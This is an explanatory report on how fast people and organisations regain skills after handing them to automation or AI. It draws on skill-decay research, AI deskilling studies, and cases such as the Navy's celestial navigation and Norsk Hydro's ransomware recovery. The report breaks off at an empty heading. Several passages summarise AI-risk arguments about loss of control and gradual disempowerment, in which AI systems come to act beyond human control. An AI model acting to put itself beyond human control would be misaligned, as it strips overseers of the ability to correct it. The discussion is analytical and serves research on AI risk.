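# How fast societies can relearn delegated skills under pressure

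## What does it mean to relearn a delegated skill, and what is in dispute?

In 1998 the United States Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation, which involves finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant, because satellite positioning had made the skill look outdated. The Navy ended the training across the fleet in 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), brief lessons returned to the academy in 2015 because the Navy had begun to fear cyberattacks on its electronic systems and, as one officer said, "there's no backup".

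People, firms and countries constantly hand over skills to machines, contractors or other countries, and most of the time they never need them back. The exceptions matter more now that generative AI is taking over parts of writing, programming, analysis and medical judgement. If a society came to rely on AI for much of its skilled work and then lost access to it or stopped trusting it, people would have to take that work back, and how long they needed would matter a great deal. Some writers on AI risk expect the handover to be hard or impossible to undo. The opposing view is that people would relearn what they needed, as they have after wars, embargoes and the failure of earlier machines.

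### Terms

A *delegated skill* is one that a person, organisation or society once exercised and now leaves to a machine or an outside supplier. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, so taking a skill back may mean changing who decides as well as retraining the people who do the work. The dispute here is about how reversible this whole arrangement is. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero use "reversibility" more narrowly, for whether the effects of a single task can be undone, which is easy for a draft email but not for a deleted database.

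*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse. *Never-skilling* is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a machine now does the work that would have taught it. A navigator who took star sights every day in 1990 may have lost the skill by 2015, whereas an officer commissioned in 2010 may never have learned it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of both in people who use AI. Endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) in about 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. That study was observational, and Cash and colleagues write only that the tool may have caused the decline. In an experiment with high school students learning new mathematics, those who could have an AI solve their practice problems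 did better in practice than students who had no AI help, but worse on a later test without AI. Students whose AI tutor probed their understanding and withheld the answers did no worse on the test than the unaided group.

*Relearning* can mean that a person regains a skill they used to have, or that an organisation or society regains one with new people. A former navigator benefits from *savings*, the practice time saved when someone learns a skill a second time, but a new recruit does not, because they are learning it for the first time.

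The recruit needs a teacher, often in person, because much skill consists of *tacit knowledge*, which people cannot fully put into words and pass on mainly by working together. *Surviving experts* are people who can still perform a delegated skill well enough to teach it. An *intact sector* is an industry, institution or country that kept the skill, or kept the tools and teachers needed to rebuild it. The Navy had access to both. The US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help Annapolis rebuild.

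In manufacturing, a *learning curve* is the regular fall in labour per unit as an organisation's cumulative output grows. A shipyard, for example, usually needs fewer hours for its tenth hull than for its first. *Organisational forgetting* is the loss of production experience when output stops or staff leave.

The remaining terms concern emergencies. A *forced reversion* is a sudden return to older methods because the newer ones are no longer available, as when a ship's satellite receiver fails in mid-ocean. *Degraded operation* is running a service at lower output or quality while its normal system is missing. The ship's navigator, for example, may fix its position to within a mile and a half, while the satellites gave it to within feet. *Buffer time* is how long stocks and degraded operation can keep people alive and essential services running.

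*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible, though usage varies. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) survey existing definitions in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and find that they often concern a failure to constrain the AI system itself. They prefer a broader definition, in which being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. Under this definition, people could lose control of something they care about, such as their food supply, just because AI disrupted it, even if no machine was in charge.

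### Four levels of loss and recovery

Janet Frances Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that unchecked deskilling can erode the expertise of individuals and the capacity of organisations. Industries and whole societies can lose skills too. Recovery time differs between these levels because skills are kept in different places at each one.

A person holds a skill in memory and restores it through practice. *AI as Teammate*, a 2026 paper on medical training, treats deskilling as one of three harms to learners and says that its remedy, bringing back the practice that AI displaced, is in principle the most straightforward of the three. Working hospitals still have to find time for that practice.

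An organisation can keep all its staff and still be unable to do the work, because part of the skill lies in its routines, manuals and division of labour. In *AI Debris*, a study of what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system, Frimpong (2026) lists a shortage of skilled staff, the loss of tacit knowledge and weaker confidence in human judgement. Checklists and escalation paths built around the system's outputs may also stay in place, so managers have to rewrite procedures as well as retrain people. Direct evidence is thin. Frimpong's example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women's applications, but Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows how exposure to it affected recruiters' judgement. Better evidence comes from a study by Aalto University researchers of an accounting firm where reliance on automation eroded staff competence, according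 to Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes*.

How fast an industry can relearn a skill depends on its suppliers and tools. After satellite positioning arrived, sextant sales fell to a few thousand a year, mostly to yachtsmen who wanted a backup, according to the president of Weems & Plath, a Maryland firm that has sold the instruments since 1928. Those buyers kept sextants in production, and the Naval Academy still had its old ones. Without either, the Navy would have had to find or create a manufacturer before it could train anyone, and a new manufacturer would have had to train its own workers first.

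The supply of teachers limits how fast a society can relearn a skill. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep proficiency in celestial navigation alive. Its membership peaked at more than 500 navigators, and it disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway, then 88, told the Los Angeles Times. New teachers must themselves be taught, so a society with very few teachers has to train more of them before it can train many practitioners.

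A skill lost at one level can survive at the next. For example, the Navy had largely stopped teaching celestial navigation, but a maritime academy in the same country still taught it every year.

### Four parts of recovery time

Recovery time runs from when a skill is lost until the work is being done properly again. It consists of the time to notice the loss, decide to act, train people, and restore output.

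People can be slow to notice that a skill is weakening. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the most visible of the harms it covers, because assessments that used to record competence start to record its decline. That holds where people are still tested without the tool. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues more pessimistically that heavy reliance on AI may leave everyday performance acceptable while the underlying skill weakens, and that the weakness may show only when conditions change. The two views are compatible if regular testing without AI reveals the decline. Whole societies can also stop testing. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the Harvard education researcher Thomas Kane, who dates a long decline in American pupils' progress to the years after policymakers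 "switched off the early warning system" of test-based accountability.

Deciding to relearn a skill takes time because the first people to return to it are worse off at first. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members copy their more successful peers. Someone who gives up AI initially earns only what their eroded skill allows, while colleagues who keep using it earn as much as before, so that person may well switch back before the skill recovers. People who take up AI face no such penalty. Lambiotte has not calibrated the model against data, and it gives no dates for any real profession, but it offers a reason why a group might put off a return that would leave all its members better prepared.

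Training is the part of relearning that people usually measure, and the Navy spent few hours on it. The academy's lessons took three hours of a broader navigation course. Commissioned officers at the Navy's surface warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island, had 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, according to the magazine Ocean Navigator.

Restoring output means having enough people do the work to the required standard. Three hours of celestial navigation instruction at Annapolis did not achieve that. An academy spokeswoman said midshipmen learned the theory, but "they do not learn to use the sextant". *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own announcement, adds that nearly 600 midshipmen a year were introduced to the subject on summer cruises and gained a practical understanding of what a day's work in navigation involves. Neither source reports how many could have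 navigated a ship home by the stars.

Most claims of fast recovery count only training time. The Navy needed 26 hours to teach an officer the full subject of celestial navigation, but it ended fleet training in 2006, restored it for ships' navigators in 2011, brought it back to the academy in 2015 and expected a curriculum for enlisted quartermasters in 2016. (Arneson dates the academy's removal of the subject to 2006, probably because some teaching continued after the full course ended in 1998.) Those ten years do not show how fast the Navy could have moved, because its satellites worked throughout and nothing forced it to hurry. A navy forced to revert might make the decision within days, but building a curriculum, finding instructors and putting enough trained people on enough ships would still take longer than the course.

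### The two arguments

The worry that delegation to AI might be permanent comes from writers on AI risk. The *Preconditions* essay traces it back to Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). It then follows the idea through the "gradual disempowerment" argument of Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), which holds that people lose influence step by step as AI takes over social functions, to a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that focuses on lost skill. Sahoo argues that human inefficiency encourages deeper delegation, delegation reduces human capacity, and people with less capacity find it increasingly hard to resist, until the path becomes irreversible. Sceptics answer that societies have recovered delegated skills before.

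Their case seems to have no standard statement. Its premises are these:

1. The knowledge still exists, in books, records, tools and living people.
2. People learn fast when they must.
3. Institutions reorganise under threat.
4. History shows it: societies have regained skills under pressure before.

It follows, on this view, that a society could take back what it had delegated to AI if it ever had to.

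Frimpong rejects the conclusion but describes it as a common assumption among organisations, which often expect capability to return by itself once they remove an AI system. The individual premises have better-known supporters. The Navy acted on the first when it built its new lessons around the fifteenth edition of a standard textbook, *Dutton's Nautical Navigation*. For the second, *AI as Teammate* offers its straightforward remedy, and Cash and colleagues offer a more basic argument. They expect skills to decay when people hand them to AI entirely, but think that the general abilities beneath those skills, such as working memory and selective attention, may hold up better. Their evidence is indirect. Training programmes have mostly failed to raise such abilities, which suggests that the abilities resist change. Cash and colleagues leave open the effects of reliance that lasts decades or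 begins in early childhood, and they do not claim that a whole society could reverse its dependence. Arneson, an official advocate of the third premise, reports that the Chief of Naval Operations ordered the subject back into the curriculum and that the Navy made it a lasting requirement. The fourth rests on cases such as wartime training, the US military's return to counterinsurgency and Cuba's return to oxen and bicycles.

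The opposing case has three premises:

1. Few surviving experts will remain to teach the skill.
2. No sector will be intact, because all of them will have delegated at about the same time.
3. There will be too little time, because the crisis will move faster than people can learn.

Even a society that could relearn everything in principle would then fail to do so when it counted.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) supports the first of these premises. It starts from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. It adds that people who learn a task with AI agents may never develop the foundations of expertise, so experts who retire would not be replaced. In Lambiotte's model, the number and position of experts are especially important. Two populations with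 the same use of AI and the same average skill can end in opposite states, one returning to independent work and the other relying completely on AI. The outcome depends on whether the skill is held by people who still work without AI or by people who have come to rely on it. The second premise is part of Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which the economy, culture and the state all shift towards AI. For the third, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls the handover of power a vicious cycle for which he knows no good solution, and warns that other AI disasters could arrive earlier and faster. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model, goes further and posits a threshold of AI capability beyond which dependence cannot be undone.

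The *Preconditions* essay disputes the sceptics' third premise. It argues that American institutions had lost much of their capacity to correct course before AI arrived, and cites a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy issues, in which majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. But the study covers two decades of ordinary politics, so it is weak evidence of how the same institutions behave when a threat is immediate, which is the situation the sceptics have in mind.

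Much of the disagreement is about whether small-scale evidence applies to whole societies. The evidence that people relearn quickly comes from individuals, who usually have a teacher, a textbook and working equipment, but a society may be short of all of these. The pessimists also extrapolate, from losses of skill that researchers measured over months in clinics and classrooms to a permanent loss across a civilisation. Either side can cite the Navy's return to celestial navigation. The Navy had the textbook, the instruments and the will to act when it wanted them, as well as an instructor at Kings Point, whose academy had kept teaching the subject when Annapolis and the Coast Guard Academy dropped their courses.

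## How quickly does a person regain a skill after long disuse?

Psychologists measure savings with a method that comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who published his results in 1885. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them without a mistake, waited, and then memorised the same lists again. Savings compare the two occasions:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

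Suppose an officer takes the Navy's 26-hour course, drops the subject for years, and then needs six and a half hours to return to her old standard. Her savings, the share of the original training time she no longer needs, are (26 − 6.5) ÷ 26, or 75%. A recruit who has never studied the subject has savings of zero. The measure detects memory that an ordinary test misses, because people who recall almost nothing of what they learned may still relearn it quickly. Because savings are a proportion, relearning time still depends on the length of the original training. At 75%, a 26-hour course takes less than a day to relearn, but a ten-year medical training takes two and a half years.

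### How much skill fades

Researchers have more often measured how much skill people lose than how long they take to regain it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. It measured loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the average score after the gap minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores vary from person to person). Immediately after training, *d* was −0.01, or practically no loss. After more than 365 days without use, it was −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of freshly trained people would outperform the average person who hasn't used the skill for over a year.

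The losses were larger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, and larger for tasks that demand accuracy than for those that demand speed. That is bad news for taking work back from AI, since reading scans and checking code are cognitive tasks that demand accuracy. However, 88% of the data points came from laboratory studies, whose volunteers seldom have a professional's experience. Earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues cite describe overlearning, practice that continues after a person becomes proficient, as the most important influence on retention. A doctor with twenty years in the job has done a great deal of it, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate how much skill she would lose.

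*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger review, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It covers skills that involve movement, so it applies better to pilots and surgeons than to programmers. People who stopped using such a skill had lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when tests measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when tests measured speed.

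The review also warns that retention tests often mix forgetting with relearning. Someone who gets ten attempts at a task after a year away may do badly on the first and well by the tenth, and an average over all ten will hide most of the loss. This means that people can relearn fast enough to distort a test while they are taking it.

### How fast it comes back

Studies that timed relearning mostly suggest that people regain skills quickly. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, cites a 1972 literature survey by Gardlin and Sitterley. The survey found that people typically returned to their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials, which is a saving of more than 50% in Ebbinghaus's terms.

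Pilots provide some of the most practical evidence. In a 1971 study that Gawron describes, commercial pilots flew progressively worse on check rides until about five and a half years after they had qualified. They regained proficiency with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots needed about twice as much ground instruction and two and a half hours of flying. The study counted years from certification, so the pilots may have flown during that time. In a 1973 study of 15 naval aviators, those who had not flown for one or two years did slightly worse on a simulated carrier landing than current pilots, and a second year away made no further difference. Another researcher surveyed Army aviators the same year and suggested that units would get better pilots for less money by excusing them from routine flying and retraining them when needed.

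People forget how to carry out procedures sooner than they lose skill at physical control. In a 1972 study of simulated space flight, Sitterley and Berge found that volunteers' continuous control of the vehicle held up moderately well for about three months without practice, but their performance of procedures had deteriorated strongly after one month. The volunteers improved after a single warm-up run and were proficient again after five.

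A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar division among airline pilots, who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study tested what the pilots had retained and did not time their relearning. It suggests that people could base their confidence in an old skill on the part that lasts best, since a pilot who can still land smoothly may not notice that she has become worse at working out where she is.

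### Relearning alone and in teams

The most complete recent experiment, *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025), followed the same people through training, a long gap and retraining. It placed 81 American university students in 27 teams of three. They played a computer simulation of an explosion on an offshore oil rig, in which they had ten minutes to shut off valves and to heal and rescue survivors, using oil-rig workers, helicopters and boats. In team missions each member controlled one of these three groups, and in individual missions each player controlled all three. A perfect score was 600 points.

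The students trained for five hours over two days. After a break averaging 73 days (range 40 to 169), they returned for one two-hour session in which they again alternated between individual and team missions.

| Average score | Before training | End of training | First mission after the gap | Third mission after the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4 | 141 | 86 | 162 |
| Teams | 7 | 279 | 211 | 299 |

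Individuals lost about 40% of what they had gained in training, but by their third mission back they were doing better than before. Arthur and colleagues did not calculate savings, but five hours of training and at most two of retraining give a rough estimate of at least 60%.

The students relearned the task under favourable conditions. A guide stayed on a second screen throughout, the equipment worked, and the best performers won cash prizes. The task had also taken them only five hours to learn originally. Each extra day away lowered the score on the first mission back by about 0.6 points, but the experiment cannot show the effect of an absence of several years.

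The teams' losses depended on how they restarted. Seventeen teams began the session with an individual mission for each member, and their first team score was 35 points below their score at the end of training. The other ten began with a team mission and scored 93 points below their end-of-training score. Part of this difference came from practice, since the seventeen teams had already spent ten minutes on the task before their first team mission. But the type of practice also mattered. Individual scores fell by about 54 points whether or not a team mission had come first, so ten minutes of teamwork did not help people perform alone.

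Arthur and colleagues attribute this to what each mission lets people practise. A student who restarts alone has to rehearse all three roles, instead of the one she would rehearse in a team, and so refreshes both her own job and her knowledge of what her teammates are doing. If the same is true in workplaces, a surgical team or control-room crew returning to manual work would do better to have its members practise the whole task separately before trying it together. Where no one person can do the whole task, members could still practise parts of each other's roles.

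The researchers had not predicted this result and say that others need to replicate it. Only ten teams restarted together, and all the teams were students who did not interact outside the laboratory. Earlier experiments by Nancy Cooke and colleagues, in which three-person crews operated a simulated drone, point to a different weakness. The crews' coordination deteriorated within ten weeks, and differences in how members interacted explained more of the decline in performance than differences in individual competence did. That loss was also short-lived. There is little other evidence on teams. A search for work on skill decay from 2012 to mid-2024 found 67 papers on individuals and three on teams.

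### After people lose AI help

All the studies so far concern people who stopped doing a task. Someone who uses AI may still do the task every day but leave the hardest part to the AI, and research on what happens when that person loses access to it is only just beginning.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. Some could consult an AI assistant, GPT-5, on the first twelve. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%. A control group that had worked unaided throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

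The measured gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with an AI assistant could pass that test without knowing fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, which may have left people who were weaker at math in the AI group. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and ran a second experiment with 585 people, whom they screened with a short test before anyone had AI. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

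Most of the harm in the second experiment was among people who used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect what kind of person asks for answers. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after losing the assistant, with 76% correct against 89%.

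The volunteers had presumably learned fractions at school and cannot have forgotten them after 15 minutes with a chatbot, so it is hard to see these results as the loss of a skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel harder, so people give up sooner. The control group had also just practised on a dozen similar problems and may have been warmed up. The experiment ended after three problems, so it cannot show whether either effect would fade within minutes or grow with months of use. If AI does make people less persistent, it would also hinder relearning, which takes effort. But the volunteers faced no penalty for wrong answers, whereas people who needed a skill in an emergency would have strong reasons to keep trying.

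A Polish study found that adenoma detection in unaided colonoscopies fell by six percentage points after clinics introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues used the records of 19 experienced endoscopists in four centres to compare 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers saw the drop in several centres and in most of the endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

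Nobody had assigned patients or periods at random, however. The review notes that a change in the mix of patients, seasonal variation or an existing trend could explain some of the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The drop was steeper in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That might mean better doctors had more skill to lose, but unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

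The study also did not test what happens after doctors stop using AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* explains that the tool was available on only some days, so the doctors were still using it regularly when they did procedures without it. The researchers' explanation involves attention as much as ability. They suggest that constant exposure to such tools can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without them.

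A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, which was no different from their starting level once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary and would disappear some time after the tool was removed.

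Their results are consistent with that but do not establish it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial also pooled all the examinations from its last phase, which would hide a dip that lasted only for each doctor's first few weeks. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in that phase, and one performed only 14.

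None of these AI studies measured how long recovery took. Liu and colleagues stopped too early, Budzyń and colleagues never removed the tool, and Pedersen and colleagues found no loss of skill. To measure recovery, researchers would have to take AI away from people who had come to depend on it and test them at regular intervals. Until someone does, estimates of how quickly professionals would recover have to rely on older studies of pilots and students. Those studies suggest that people regain a modest skill after hours or days of practice, and a complex one in substantially less time than their original training took.

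### Lapsed experts and people who never learned

Those estimates assume that the person once had the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 mostly junior engineers learning Trio, a Python programming library that none of them knew. They were given two tasks to complete with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors in code. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial, the engineers with the assistant did not finish significantly faster.

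The engineers in the AI group produced working code with Trio but learned less about it, so if they later lost the assistant, they would be learning much of the library for the first time rather than relearning it. How they used the assistant seems to have mattered. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who left it to write the code scored below 40%. The exercise was short and used a single library, though, and the engineers had at least a year's experience of Python to fall back on.

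*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for the same effect over several years in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Users whose records showed stronger signs that AI was replacing practice tended to improve more slowly. The pattern did not hold for those who had qualified for elite programming contests, perhaps because people who use AI to support their practice are more likely to qualify than those who use it as a substitute. The data are observational, but they suggest that AI use does not stop everyone from becoming an expert.

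A group's recovery time can depend heavily on its mix of lapsed experts and newcomers. If ten officers with savings of 75% have all let their celestial navigation lapse, retraining them takes 65 hours of study in total. If five of them retire and are replaced by five people who never learned the subject, the total rises to 162.5 hours, even though the remaining officers are no worse than before. An employer could easily miss this change. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption mostly show how people use skills they already have, and rarely whether newcomers are acquiring them. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

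## What happens when an organisation suddenly loses its automation?

Aalto University researchers studied a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees that sold IT and accounting services to other businesses. Its accountants used a program that managed clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. The company lost this automation in 2015, when its managers decided to run everything on one system and dropped the program. The replacement could not do the same work.

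*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what followed. It says the firm had used the program for over a decade, but a follow-up paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), gives the period as seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

### Steps that nobody knew about

Fixed assets lose value with age, and accountants write off part of their cost each year as depreciation. In Finland a company can record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another in its tax return, so someone has to track the difference, which otherwise grows each year and becomes hard to trace. There is little official guidance on the practical side, and accountants learn the work mainly by doing it. With the program, they only had to enter an asset's price and a depreciation method. It calculated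 both sets of figures and filled in a copy of the tax form.

The program was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its results, although they were legally responsible for them. They rarely opened a feature that explained its calculations. The firm assigned one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others about rule changes. One colleague admitted to tuning out during these sessions because the software would handle the changes anyway. The accountant who ran the sessions disliked the decision to drop the program and left the firm soon afterwards.

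While the firm was preparing the new system, the accountants could not list the functions they needed because they did not know everything the old program did. The firm left out what someone had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated depreciation differences. None of the accountants realised that they now had to allocate these themselves. The mistake came to light when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets did not match. The two papers put the delay at anything from several months to a year, and the 2018 paper adds that two years of allocations were missing.

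Much of the firm's recovery time passed before it noticed the loss. It might have taken longer to notice if outsiders had not been checking the figures.

### Two years of relearning

The accountants began by copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet to work out its logic, and compared their own calculations with old client records that they could still open offline. That was enough for the simpler cases. They also studied the tax rules, worked through problems together and wrote manuals. Managers made them attend courses run by the chamber of commerce, which had previously been optional. For the hardest cases, the firm hired consultants from the program's supplier, who traced the missing allocations and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said that the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

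By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not say when the accountants reached the standard the work required. Managing fixed assets by hand was also expensive. One accountant who had spent a small part of her time on fixed assets now spent most of it on them, and the accounting manager complained that the manual work consumed almost the whole profit margin. The firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts again.

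This is a small body of evidence. The 2018 study drew on 18 interviews, and only three interviewees had used both the old and the new system. The follow-up had 25 interviews with 16 people, four of whom had lost skills themselves. Nobody tested the accountants, so the evidence for both the decline and the recovery is what people remembered. At least one of the three had never done the work by hand before the program arrived, so she was learning it for the first time while her colleague was relearning it.

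As Frimpong would expect, the skill did not return by itself, but the firm rebuilt much of it within about two years, with a good deal of help. The supplier's consultants still understood the task, the chamber of commerce taught courses on it, and the head of the accounting unit was highly proficient. Some other Finnish companies had never stopped doing the work manually. If the skill had not survived elsewhere in the sector, the accountants would have had only the old program's outputs and the tax code to learn from, and these had taught them to handle only the simpler cases.

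### An aluminium company on paper

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had no time to prepare when hackers disabled computers across the company in the early hours of 19 March 2019. They used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. According to the BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m*, the attack hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites. Hydro (2019) announced the same day that it was switching to manual operations as far as possible, so it was operating in a degraded state within hours.

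Four of Hydro's five business areas kept output close to normal after the cyber attack by using laborious manual procedures, according to the company. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, makes aluminium parts to order for more than 30,000 customers, and many of its plants stopped. It was back to half its capacity by 21 March, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). Five days later, Hydro said three of the division's four units were at 70–80% of normal output, while the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill. By 28 March the three units had reached 80–85% and Building Systems 40–50%, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*.

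Production took weeks to recover, and the computer systems took much longer. On 5 April the company said that most operations were at or near normal levels but that reporting, billing and invoicing were still delayed, according to Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro's Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019). Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019), published on 23 April, still put Extruded Solutions' output at about 85%, though that figure may have been a few weeks old. More than three months after the attack, the BBC reported that a full recovery was many months away.

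Hydro's sales figures give a rough idea of the output it lost. Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the first quarter of 2019, down from 362,000 a year earlier, according to Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019). The division had already planned to sell somewhat less, so the attack probably reduced its sales by less than 29,000 tonnes. The attack affected only the last 13 days of the quarter. At the previous year's rate, the division would have sold about 52,000 tonnes in those days, so on those assumptions it lost up to about half of its sales in that period. Hydro later estimated that the attack cost it around 800 million Norwegian kroner in total.

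Hydro's factories could keep working because their production equipment did not depend directly on the company's central IT platform, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature by the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil. But they could not have kept going for long without customer lists and order books. Plants that had this information on paper sometimes had it by luck. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a sales manager in Belgium who had printed the whole order book hours before anyone noticed the attack. His plant built its manual system around that printout. A team in Hamburg relied on a list of 16,000 spare parts, printed months earlier as part of an emergency plan. In Britain, technical staff drew plans with pencils and rulers and faxed them to customers. Instead of going back to paper, an IT team in Denmark bought a server and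 25 computers and wrote a new program to run the shop floor at four plants.

Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that former employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return and help. Briggs was writing for Microsoft, which had worked on the recovery, but the BBC also reports that some long-retired workers came back. Neither source gives the number who returned or how much output depended on them, so the episode is weak evidence for a policy of recalling retirees. It does show that Hydro could still call on people who knew the old system.

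Hydro's employees also had less to relearn than the Finnish accountants. They could still run the presses and furnaces, but they mostly lacked information about what to make and for whom.

### Power restored by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The distributors sent workers to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power returned everywhere within one to six hours.

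Restoring normal operation took far longer. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months after the attack. The attackers had destroyed the software inside communication devices at 16 substations, so staff had to keep operating the breakers there on site instead of remotely.

The Ukrainian workers restored power quickly because their equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Experts told Zetter that many American grid control systems lacked a manual backup, and that American workers might have found it much harder to restore power. A more modern grid could therefore have had a longer blackout after the same attack.

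### Hospitals without their records

When ransomware disables a hospital's computers, staff go back to paper charts, handwritten prescriptions and messengers. Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay measured the effect on patients in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), using records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, about four in a hundred died there, compared with about three in normal times. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

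So the hospitals kept most of their capacity but gave worse care. The figures cannot separate the effect of poor paper skills from that of other causes, such as missing test results or medical histories, which practice with paper would not restore.

Ireland's public health service had a longer interruption after a ransomware attack on 14 May 2021. It shut down all its computers, staff across the country switched to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the service still took about four months to restore its servers.

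Hospitals also reduce the work they have to do by hand. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Seattle Children's cancelled all outpatient appointments and non-emergency surgery on 19 July and had its systems back by 22 July, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The questions health system CIOs have after the global IT outage*. Most American hospitals had also restored patient care by then. Duke University Health System trained more than 100 IT staff within a day to repair the computers rather than to work without them, which was sensible because the fault had been identified and a fix was available.

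### Stopping work altogether

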